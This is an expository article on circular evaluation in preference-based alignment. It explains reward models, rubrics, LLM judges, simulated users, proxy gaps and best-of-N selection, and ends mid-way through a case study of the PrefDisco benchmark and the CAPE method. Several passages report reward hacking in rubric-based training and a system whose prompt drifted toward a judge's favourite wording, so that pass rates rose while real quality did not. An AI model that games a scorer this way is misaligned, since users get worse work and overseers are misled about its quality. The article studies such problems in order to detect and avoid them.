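# Circular evaluation of preference-based methods, and how to separate diagnostic measures from outcome measures

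## Preference models and the two jobs of a score

In research on aligning language models with what people want, circular evaluation means judging a method by a score that shares assumptions, data or a model with the method itself. The problem arises because developers cannot observe users' wishes directly, so they build a stand-in, such as a list of desirable qualities or a second model that predicts people's choices. They then often use this stand-in both to shape the assistant and to grade the result.

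Suppose the developer of a medical assistant assumes that patients care about two attributes of an explanation, its levels of technical jargon and empathy. The assistant asks a patient about both, learns that the patient wants plain words and a lot of reassurance, and writes its answer to suit. The developer then grades the answer on jargon and empathy, and it scores high. But if the patient mainly wanted to know whether to go to hospital that night, they may be no better off, and the developer couldn't detect this by grading those two attributes.

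Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, built a benchmark with this structure. For each pairing of an invented user with a problem, a profile lists the attributes θ<sub>j</sub> that matter, the value v<sub>j</sub> that the user prefers on each, and a weight w<sub>j</sub> for its importance, with the weights summing to 1. The assistant has to discover the profile by asking questions. A grading function g<sub>j</sub> then rates the response r on each attribute, up to a maximum of 5, and the total is

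$$\text{PrefAlign} = \sum_j w_j \, g_j(r, v_j)$$

If empathy has a weight of 0.7 and jargon has a weight of 0.3, the answer's scores of 5 for empathy and 3 for jargon give a total of 4.4. The benchmark checks separately whether the answer is correct.

### What stands in for the user

A *preference model* is any account of what users want, explicit or learned, that a method relies on. The profile of weighted attributes in PrefDisco is written out in full, but other preference models are harder to see.

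A *reward model* is a model that developers train on human comparisons to predict which response people prefer. In the standard recipe, which Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe, annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt x. The reward model r gives every response a single number, and the Bradley–Terry model turns a pair of numbers into the probability that one response beats the other:

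$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins with a probability of about 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins with a probability of about 0.88. Training adjusts r to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Developers then use r to guide further training or to discard weak responses before a user sees them.

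Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. That is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them, that only the difference in reward counts, and that it does not matter which annotator judged which pair. Real people break these assumptions. For example, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, because a different attribute decides each comparison. It also reports a proof that when annotators differ in taste, their pairwise choices alone are not enough to determine how those tastes are distributed.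 A reward model may therefore fit a mix of preferences that no actual user has.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often weighted, that a person or model uses to score a response item by item. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. They require the criteria to be explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and independently checkable. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets out the simplest version, in which each criterion gets a verdict of 0 or 1 and the score is the weighted sum of the verdicts. PrefAlign uses the same sum but with grades instead of verdicts.

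An *LLM judge* is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare the outputs of other models. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish its use for measuring performance, for improving a model through rewards or feedback, and for producing training data. The same judge can easily be used both to improve a model and to evaluate it. A judge applies a preference model even when nobody has specified one. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, had judges rate responses on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness and also state an overall preference, without telling them how to weigh the five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the style rating correlated with the overall score at 0.999 and the conciseness rating at 0.114, which implies a weighting that no designer chose.

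A *simulated user* is a program, usually a language model with a persona, that stands in for a person in a test. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes using simulated users to train interactive systems as well as to evaluate them. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which drew on 909 real conversations between people and models, adding a profile of the user's knowledge and writing style to the persona raised the simulator's rank correlation with human judgements from 0.61 to 0.77. A persona that also lists what the user wants contains a preference model.

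### "Did this part work?" and "Are users better served?"

A *diagnostic measure* is a score that shows whether a particular part of a method works as designed. An *outcome measure* shows whether users are better served, and is defined without using the method's preference model. For the medical assistant, a diagnostic measure would show whether the questions uncovered the patient's preference about jargon and whether the answer matched it. An outcome measure would show whether patients who saw both answers would choose this answer over the one the assistant gives when it asks no questions.

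The most direct way to find that out is to ask them for a *holistic judgement*, which is a user's overall verdict on a response or conversation, given without a list of criteria. It leaves room for considerations that no designer thought to list. Chen and colleagues also call a single undivided score from an LLM judge holistic, but it is a different kind of measure because it still depends on the judge's own weights.

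Li and colleagues deliberately left holistic ratings out of PrefDisco because they obscure specific deficiencies. They are right about diagnosis, since a developer can't tell from a poor overall rating whether the assistant asked the wrong questions or asked good ones and ignored the replies. But omitting the overall rating also removes the one measure that could have shown that the list itself was wrong.

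The established terms closest to "diagnostic" and "outcome" are "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" evaluation. In *SPHERE*, a template for documenting evaluations, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call tests of a system's internal capabilities "intrinsic" and tests of its performance in real-world scenarios "extrinsic". Their intrinsic examples include retrieval hit rate, and their extrinsic examples include a study in which 12 professional journalists worked with a tool for finding story angles and with a rival tool, then rated both. They advise researchers to check how well internal metrics track real-world usefulness. The two pairs of terms overlap only partly, because "extrinsic" describes the setting of a test. If a company put its assistant in front of thousands of real patients and graded every conversation with the rubric it had trained on, the test would be extrinsic but its score would still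 be diagnostic.

### Four places where a preference model can enter

One preference model can enter an evaluation in four places:

1. **The method.** The assistant asks about the listed attributes, trains on the reward model, or selects its outputs with a judge.
2. **The test users or test data.** Simulated users hold preferences from the same list, or the same model wrote the test cases.
3. **The scorer.** The same reward model, rubric or judge grades the individual items.
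4. **The combining rule.** The same weights turn the item scores into a total.

An evaluation is circular when the method shares its preference model with at least one of the other three. The models need not be identical to count as shared. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) count a judge as related to the model that generated the training data if they are the same model, if one descends from the other, or if both belong to the same model family.

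*ProSocialAlign* (2025) is a clear example. It steers answers to risky questions toward empathy, sensitivity, non-judgement, truthfulness and helpfulness, using a preference vector to weight each quality. Its developers scored the answers with the same reward models they had used in training, and combined the rewards by taking their inner product with the same preference vector. On the developers' own test set, with a Llama 3 base model, the method scored 0.829 against 0.693 for the best alternative. These scores fairly measure how closely the answers follow the vector, but finding out whether a person in distress would prefer them requires the separate human evaluation that the developers also ran. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), all four places draw on PrefDisco.

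The combining rule is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a weighted sum looks like routine arithmetic. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) argues that the weights are a testable claim about relative importance. Suppose an independent grader gives one answer 5 for empathy and 2 for jargon, and a rival answer 3 and 5. With the method's weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first answer wins by 4.1 to 3.6. With equal weights, the same grades make it lose by 3.5 to 4.0. The choice to add the scores also matters, because a response that fails a critical criterion can earn back the lost reward by satisfying easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out.

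A circular design does not prove that a particular score is inflated. *ActReview* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to help prepare the training data, build the rubrics, compute the reward and judge the results for a system that writes peer reviews. It therefore added Claude as a *held-out evaluator*, meaning a judge that had played no part in building, training or selecting the method, and had human annotators compare the same pairs of outputs. It found no sign that GPT-5.4 was unusual in favouring the system, but conceded that the check could not rule out every effect of GPT-5.4's role in training. How much a shared model inflates a score depends on what the model's judgements leave out and how strongly the method optimises for them.

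### Why fresh questions and larger samples do not help

Circularity is easy to confuse with data contamination, which *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines as the presence of benchmark questions, or paraphrases of them, in a model's training data. The model may then have memorised the answers. As one remedy, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends holding back a set of questions that no model has seen, but this does not remove the circularity that comes from a shared preference model. Bose and colleagues guarded properly against contamination by testing only on problems that their method had not seen in training, but the criteria, the simulated users and the judge still came from one benchmark.

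There is some evidence that the two faults also behave differently. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues found the strongest bias in the smallest student models, whereas contamination tends to affect larger models more. They suggest that large models are better at memorising test items, while small ones pick up mostly surface habits such as format, which a related judge then rewards.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes an older, statistical sense of "circular analysis", also called double dipping, which means using the same dataset to choose what to test and then to test it. For example, a researcher might sort neurons into groups by their baseline activity and then report that the groups changed differently. New data would expose that mistake, but if the problem is a shared preference model, grading new data in the same way would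 reproduce the old result.

Chehbouni and colleagues tie random error to reliability, which is whether repeated measurement gives the same result, and systematic error to validity, which is whether the score reflects the intended concept. A larger sample reduces random error but not systematic error. A judge can also give consistent verdicts without measuring the intended quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested whether judges keep their verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone, and whether they change it when a small edit alters that quality. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second.

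*Differential bias* is an error that favours one of the compared methods, so it distorts the comparison. If a systematic error instead raises every method's score equally, it cancels out. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an example of differential bias from a test of cooperating agents. The judge's mistake was correlated with the condition under study, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise to it.

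A shared judge can have the same effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini both as one of its training judges and as the grader on HealthBench, a rubric-scored health benchmark, so the researchers regraded the saved responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. The score of the model trained with GPT-4o as its only judge fell from 33.5 to 28.5 percent, while that of the model trained with a Qwen judge fell from 31.0 to 29.0 percent. The Qwen-judged model's new half-point lead is too small to be reliable, but drops of five and two points are hard to explain by an error that affects all methods equally. The paper's own method, which combines several judges, ranked first under both graders.

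A matching score can still be useful. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term circularity for search systems whose design incorporates the evaluation signal. It gives the example of BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keyword. If BM25's own top ten results defined what counts as relevant, BM25 would score perfectly, but nobody would accept that as evidence of good search. The paper makes an exception for work on efficiency. Someone building a faster BM25 needs to know whether the new version returns the same results as the old one, so agreement with BM25 is the right thing to measure.

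The same authors studied a modern case using Umbrela, an LLM judge of whether a document answers a query. Human assessors found that reordering the results of existing search systems with Umbrela improved them, so building the judge into the method was a good idea. But Umbrela was a poor choice for scoring the reordered results, because it gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while human labels put them between 0.68 and 0.72. The high scores were useful for checking that the reordering step had followed Umbrela's standard, but they overestimated how well the systems served people who search by about a quarter of the scale.

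## Why a matching score overstates progress

A *matching score* grades responses with the method's own preference model. To see what it misses, divide the true benefit of a response to the user, B, into two parts:

$$B = M + R$$

M is the part that the preference model represents, such as suitable levels of jargon and empathy in the medical assistant's answer. R is the remainder. It covers attributes that nobody listed, interactions between attributes (a reassuring tone may only help if the advice is sound), the correctness of the answer, and the effort that the assistant demands of the user. When a developer replaces an old method with a new one, the benefit changes by

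$$\Delta B = \Delta M + \Delta R$$

but a matching score shows only ΔM, even if every grade is accurate. It therefore overstates the improvement by however much the remainder has fallen.

Suppose the medical assistant starts asking six questions before it answers, and its answers score 1.0 point higher on jargon and empathy. Answering the questions takes effort, which reduces the patient's benefit by 0.3 points. The extra reassurance pushes the advice about going to hospital down the page, which reduces the benefit by another 0.5. The patient's net gain is therefore 0.2 points, although the score rose by 1.0.

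The remainder can also rise, in which case the score understates the improvement. Optimisation makes a fall more likely, because space and attention are limited, and a method that improves graded attributes will often do so at the expense of ungraded ones. A method that searches for high scores will also tend to find responses whose scores overstate their quality.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines a "signed proxy gap" as the average score minus the average true value. If both use the same scale, subtracting the gap before optimisation from the gap afterwards separates the inflation that optimisation added from any pre-existing error. Wahi also describes a working system whose revised prompt adopted an LLM judge's favourite vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the system's rationales rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the system's precision at identifying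 defects stayed the same.

### Omitted attributes

Rubric writers may find it easier to list what a good answer contains than everything it should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. On HealthBench, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent. With weights like these, a model can raise its score by adding material that looks relevant, and mistakes in that material lower the score only slightly.

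Leaving an attribute out of the grading does the most damage when that attribute competes with a graded one. If a 200-word answer needs both reassurance and instructions, but only reassurance counts, the highest-scoring answer has no instructions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) found conditions under which leaving out any one attribute always ends in catastrophe once optimisation is strong enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) builds on that result.

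### The wrong combining rule

Even with a complete list and correct grades, a score can pick the wrong response if it combines the grades differently from the user. Take three attributes of a medical answer: plain wording, empathy, and clear advice on when to go to hospital. Their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One response earns grades of (5, 5, 0) and another earns (4, 3, 4):

$$0.5 \cdot 5 + 0.3 \cdot 5 + 0.2 \cdot 0 = 4.0$$

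$$0.5 \cdot 4 + 0.3 \cdot 3 + 0.2 \cdot 4 = 3.7$$

The first response has the higher score, but a patient for whom the hospital advice is a must-have will choose the second.

Raising the third weight above about 0.26, with the other two kept in proportion, would correct the ranking of this pair. But no set of weights can reproduce a must-have in general. Suppose the patient rejects any response with a 0 for hospital advice and otherwise applies the original weights. The patient then prefers (1, 1, 1) to (5, 5, 0), and a weighted sum gives the same ranking only if the third weight exceeds 0.8. With a weight that large, the sum also ranks (1, 1, 5) above (5, 5, 3), although the patient finds both acceptable and strongly prefers the second, valuing them at 1.8 and 4.6.

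Must-haves seem to be common when people shop. *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules* (Gilbride and Allenby, 2004) models buyers who first discard every option that fails a screen and then weigh up the rest. In its study of camera choices, 92 percent of respondents screened on at least one attribute. People may judge a chatbot's answers differently from cameras, but correctness and safety advice are obvious candidates for a screen.

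A weighted sum can penalize a critical failure very little. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how a rubric reward changed. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria were grouped so that an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to get credit, naming an item no longer raised the reward, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered it by only 0.8.

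*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found that changing the weights and arranging the criteria in a hierarchy brought no consistent improvement. This gives less reason to worry about the combining rule. However, a likely reason for the result is that reweighting still lets a strong grade make up for a failed one, so the experiment did not test a rule in which nothing can make up for failing a must-have criterion.

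If a rubric gives no weights, the judge has to supply its own rule. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One answer names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, and the other picks a single option in at most 12 words. Each answer passes two of the four criteria, so either could win depending on the weights.

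The combining rule matters only when each response is better on some criterion. Pan and colleagues therefore also tested a cautious rule, which names a winner only if one response is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They applied it to MultiPref, a dataset of human judgements, using each rater's own grades. The rule's winner contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6 percent of 2,707 comparisons. Replacing the rater's grades with the average of other raters' grades raised the figure to 28.8 percent, and using one other rater's grades raised it by a similar amount. So even with a complete list of criteria and an uncontroversial rule, the result can be wrong about what a user wants when the grades come from somebody else, as they do whenever a judge model fills in the rubric.

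Under strong optimisation, wrong trade-offs alone can be disastrous. Cross and colleagues study scores that rise with every attribute the user cares about but trade one off against another at the wrong rate. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it values meals too highly, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to people who hate them. That outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where improving one attribute means worsening another. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible outcomes are bounded, some score of this type leads to an outcome worth at most η to the user exactly when the frontier contains an outcome that bad. The theorem does not give the probability that training would produce such a score.

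### Selection on error

A score that is right on average can still mislead once a method uses it to choose. In *best-of-N selection*, a system generates N candidate responses and returns the one with the highest score. Write the score as

$$S = B + E$$

where the error E includes both grading mistakes and whatever the score misses by ignoring the remainder. Let B and E be independent across a large pool of candidates, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let both follow a normal distribution. A system now picks the best of 16.

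1. **The winner's score.** Variances of independent quantities add, so S has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The largest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.766. The winner's expected score is therefore 1.414 × 1.766 ≈ 2.50.
2. **The winner's benefit.** B and E contribute equally to the variance of S, so on average half of any score is benefit: E[B | S = s] = s/2. The winner's expected benefit is about 1.25, and the other 1.25 is error.
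3. **A second metric with independent error.** The winner was lucky with the first metric's error, which has no bearing on the second metric's error. That error still averages 0, so the second metric gives about 1.25, the true benefit.
4. **A second metric whose error correlates 0.6 with the first.** On average it repeats 0.6 of the first metric's error, or 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. It gives about 1.25 + 0.75 = 2.00.

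A response chosen at random would average 0 on all of these measures, so the real gain from selection is 1.25. The measured gain is twice that on the selecting score and 60 percent larger than the real gain on the related metric. In general, if a second metric's error has correlation ρ with the first metric's error, the measured gain on the second is 1.25(1 + ρ). A new judge removes the inflation only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Translation researchers have measured this problem with related metrics.

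Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's 2006 analysis. If the options are equally good and the estimates of their values are unbiased, with independent normal errors, the highest estimate exceeds that option's true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. If the true values of the three options are instead spaced one standard deviation apart, the average drops to 0.22, because luck less often decides which option wins.

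The winner's average overestimate is never negative. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. The truly best option's overestimate averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. In the best-of-16 example, this means halving every score, which gives the right answer. But the developer has to know how large the errors are, and can learn that only by comparing the score with a more trustworthy measure.

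### What a larger test changes

If the developer repeats the best-of-16 test on more prompts, the average score will settle ever more closely around 2.50. The benefit remains 1.25.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the case in which a judge passes or fails each answer. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q<sub>1</sub> the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and q<sub>0</sub> the share of wrong answers that it fails. The expected pass rate is

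$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose 60 percent of answers are correct, and the judge passes 90 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest. The expected pass rate is 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66. With 100 answers, a 95 percent confidence interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.57 to 0.75, which includes the true rate of 0.60. With 10,000 answers, it runs from about 0.65 to 0.67 and excludes the true rate, because more answers narrow the interval without correcting the judge's errors.

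Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, estimated several biases at once on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. They found that GPT-4, acting as the judge, favoured models from its own family by 0.411 on the Bradley–Terry scale, though they give no confidence interval. By that estimate, a model from GPT-4's family would win about 60 percent of its comparisons with an equally able model from another family. When they corrected for this bias and for position and length biases, the order of roughly one pair of models in ten reversed, with no new data.

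A few better measurements can reveal an effect that many biased ones hide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a student tests a plain-writing mode on 60 items. The judge gives longer text higher scores and the new mode shortens the text, so the scores show no detectable difference (−0.08 points out of 25, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98). The student then grades 15 outputs per condition by hand, without knowing which condition each came from, and uses those grades to estimate the judge's error. After correcting for that error, the student finds that the new mode helps, so the bias had hidden progress rather than exaggerated it.

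### When a matching score is harmless

Because S = B + E, the score's error about a comparison is

$$\Delta S - \Delta B = \Delta E$$

so only a differential bias distorts the comparison.

One way to avoid this bias is to keep everything except the match unchanged. Suppose a developer fixes a bug that made the assistant forget a preference the user had stated. If the number of questions, the facts and the length of the answers stay the same, and the grades are accurate, a better match is a real improvement. The developer can check most of these conditions directly.

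The other way to get a correct difference is for the compared methods to have the same average error. Wahi points out that a score that always equals the true value plus a constant ranks every response correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. If two models both return their best of 16 under the same score, and the score errs in the same way about both, each result includes an average error of 1.25, which cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Circular evaluations usually compare a method optimised for the score with a baseline that was not. The baseline's error then averages 0 and the method's averages 1.25, so the measured difference is 1.25 too large on average.

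A judge with equal error rates for both models is a weaker guarantee than equal bias. It follows from Fiedler's formula that the difference in pass rates is then

$$p_A - p_B = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)(\theta_A - \theta_B)$$

With the rates used above, the true lead is multiplied by 0.6, so a lead of 10 points appears as 6, though the models are still ranked correctly. If the judge's error rates differ between models, even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose a second model also gets 60 percent of answers right but writes more persuasive wrong ones, of which the judge catches only 50 percent. Its pass rate is 0.74, which is 8 points higher than the first model's even though the two are equally accurate.

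On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, Fiedler found that judges' error rates differed depending on which model wrote the answers. For one judge, the factor was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates could give a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive.

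### Where the score errs and how the method searches

A *proxy score* is the score a method optimises in place of the true value that the score is meant to track. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, each with a probability of 0.49. The first has a true value of 0.9 and a proxy score of 0.62, and the second has a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.48. The third is rare, with a probability of 0.02, a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.64. The proxy correlates positively with the true value because it ranks the two common outputs correctly, but it gives its highest score to the rare output, which has the lowest true value.

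How much this matters depends on how many outputs the method draws. A single random draw has an average true value of 0.743. Selecting the highest-scoring of four draws raises the average to 0.844, because four draws usually include the good output and rarely include the bad one. With 100 draws, the bad output appears 87 percent of the time and is selected whenever it appears, so the average falls to 0.466.

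Wahi's model has five outputs and two proxies that err in different places:

| Output | Probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Before any optimisation, the average true value is 0.3085. Picking the best of eight by proxy A raises it to 0.680, the highest that best-of-N selection reaches. With thousands of draws, it falls to 0.100 as output e is chosen more and more often. Selecting by proxy B never improves the true value. The best of eight is almost always output a, and the true value drops to 0.003.

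Wahi compares selection with two other kinds of search. The first stands in for training and can shift probability freely among the outputs. Under proxy A, its true value peaks at 0.666 and ends at 0.398. The second stands in for rewriting a prompt and can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. Its true value ends at 0.603 under proxy A because it never concentrates fully on the rare bad output. Under proxy B, the same limit gives no protection, and the true value ends at 0.042 while the proxy score reaches 0.870.

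Limiting how far a method moves from its starting behaviour therefore does not necessarily prevent inflation. In another of Wahi's examples, a method that barely moves ends up with a larger gap between score and truth than one that moves much further, because the small move is toward the overrated output. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that overrating a bad output can slow training even if its score is only mediocre, as long as that score is above the current average, because the model may stall near that output.

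Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which errors matter in best-of-N selection. Rank the possible responses to a prompt by score, and let Q(u) be the average true value of responses at quantile u, so that Q(0.99) describes responses that outscore 99 percent of the others. The winner's expected true value is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

The factor Nu<sup>N−1</sup> is the probability density of the winner's quantile, and it concentrates near 1 as N grows. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1 percent almost half the time. The result therefore depends on *tail calibration*, meaning how well the very highest scores correspond to true value. A score can rank ordinary responses well and still have poor tail calibration.

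If the true value is bounded and the error is independent of it, the shape of the error's distribution decides what happens as N grows:

- **Normal errors:** very large errors are so rare that an extreme score nearly always has a good response behind it, and the true value approaches its maximum.
- **Laplace errors:** large errors are more common, and the true value levels off below the maximum.
- **Heavy-tailed errors:** an extreme score mostly signals an extreme error, and the winner ends up no better than a random response.

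Selection can do worse than chance even when errors are normally distributed, if they are largest for bad responses. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a general pattern in which optimising a proxy stays useful when the goal's distribution has a heavier tail than the error's, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier.

On real data, Gui and colleagues rarely found that selecting responses by reward score did harm. They tested 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, using up to 32 candidates per prompt and answers whose correctness they could verify. In six pairings, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With InternLM2-7B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the drop reached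 17.1 points.

A score can overstate progress even when selection does no harm. In the best-of-16 example, selection always helps, but half of the reported gain is still error. The scores alone were also a poor predictor of harm. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a cap on the number of candidates would help, and measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their tail statistic reached 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy reached 0.972, but both require verified answers. The spread of the highest scores, which a developer can compute without verified answers, was below chance at 0.355.

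## When method, test users and score share one list of attributes

CAPE, which Bose and colleagues also call PEP, works out what a new user wants by asking a few questions. Its training profiles, simulated users and score all come from PrefDisco. The experiment is careful in most other respects, so it gives a good idea of how much a matching score can support.

### How PrefDisco builds a user

PrefDisco uses 100 problems from each of ten existing question sets, which cover mathematics, logic, science, medicine, general knowledge and social reasoning. Language models invented 100 people, and PrefDisco pairs each problem with ten of them, for a total of 10,000 scenarios.

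One of the invented people is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old floral designer in Hanoi who grows herbs on her balcony. One of her problems is about a school party where 60 percent of the students are girls and 40 percent of the students like to dance. Twenty boys who like to dance then join, and the share of girls falls to 58 percent. Lan has to work out how many students now like to dance. For each pairing of a person with a problem, a language model builds the profile and the rubric in three steps:

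1. It lists ways in which this person might want this problem explained. Two or three attributes concern skills that the problem requires, such as comfort with percentages. The rest are personal, such as a taste for gardening analogies. Lan's list has 23 attributes.
2. It chooses the value she prefers on each attribute and rates the attribute's importance from 1 to 5. Dividing each rating by their total gives the weights. Lan's ratings add up to 92, so an attribute with an importance of 5 has a weight of 5/92, or about 0.054.
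3. It writes one criterion for each attribute and describes what a poor, a partial and a perfect match would look like for her.

The developers picked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4 at random for each call, so that no single model's tendencies would dominate. GPT-4.1 then did all the grading for PrefAlign, one criterion at a time.

A language model also plays Lan in the conversation. The prompt for a "passive" user tells it to give the shortest factual answer and to reveal a preference only when the assistant asks about it directly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku asked whether Lan wanted to be walked through the solution step by step or given guidance on how to approach it, the simulated Lan replied only "Step by step".

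### Between a generic answer and an oracle

The developers tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of them from 2025, under three conditions. In the *baseline* condition, the model sees only the problem and writes a generic answer. In the *discovery* condition, it can question the user for up to five turns first. In the *oracle* condition, it receives the full profile. A normalised score then places the discovery answer on a scale set by the other two:

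$$\text{NormAlign} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{discovery}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A score of 0 means asking questions gained nothing over a generic answer, and 100 means it worked as well as having the whole profile. For Lan's problem, Haiku's answers scored 2.82 in the baseline condition, 2.56 in discovery and 4.06 with the oracle. Its normalised score is 100 × (−0.26)/1.24, or about −21. Haiku's second question was about the wording of the problem, and it got only one piece of information about Lan.

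Such failures were common. Of the 210 model-task combinations, 61 (29 percent) had a negative normalised score. Each score is a model's result on a whole task, not a single conversation, although both papers describe the figure as 29 percent of "attempts". The percentage is approximate because six of the 61 scores were within one point of zero and the developers' table gives no confidence intervals. Scores ranged from −50.4, for o3 on logic questions, to 40.3, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics. Models asked only 1.48 questions on average, and asking more correlated with better alignment (r = 0.445).

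Normalising makes models with different starting points easier to compare, but it magnifies small differences when the profile adds little. The developers' worked examples include these three invented users:

| Invented user | Baseline | Discovery | Oracle | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan, floral designer | 2.82 | 2.56 | 4.06 | −21 |
| Dmitri, site surveyor | 3.11 | 2.67 | 4.21 | −40 |
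| Tomoko, factory inspector | 3.71 | 3.24 | 3.96 | −188 |

The answers for Dmitri and Tomoko lost almost the same number of points, 0.44 and 0.47. Tomoko's normalised score is far worse only because the full profile would have improved her generic answer by just 0.25.

PrefAlign also doesn't measure whether an answer solves the user's problem. Dmitri's oracle answer has the highest score in the table, but it only tests a few cases and then tells him to finish the calculation himself. The judge gave it full marks for flexible timing, partly because it let him work at his own pace.

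PrefDisco guards against this by reporting accuracy separately. Across all tasks, accuracy fell from 65.2 percent in the baseline condition to 61.8 percent with the oracle and 60.1 percent in discovery. The paper attributes the fall to a cognitive cost of personalisation. However, only the prompts for the two personalised conditions tell the model that matching the user's preferences is its "primary goal", and this instruction may account for some of the lost accuracy. The accuracy check is also imperfect, since in Tomoko's example the paper marks both personalised answers as correct although they choose C and the correct option is B.

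### How CAPE fills in a profile

CAPE relies on correlations between preferences. If people who like a conversational tone also tend to like humour, the assistant can use a user's answer about tone to predict whether they like humour, instead of asking about both.

Bose and colleagues used four of PrefDisco's question sets: MedQA (medicine), AIME (competition mathematics), CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. They removed attributes that three or fewer users held, and attributes that appeared in at least 10 percent of tasks, since these require little discovery. That left 20 to 30 attributes per task, of which a typical user cares about two to four.

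The core of the method is a *belief model*, which keeps a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every attribute. In the version that performed best, this is a Bayesian linear regression. The user's preferred value on attribute c is

$$v_c = \beta_c^\top z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

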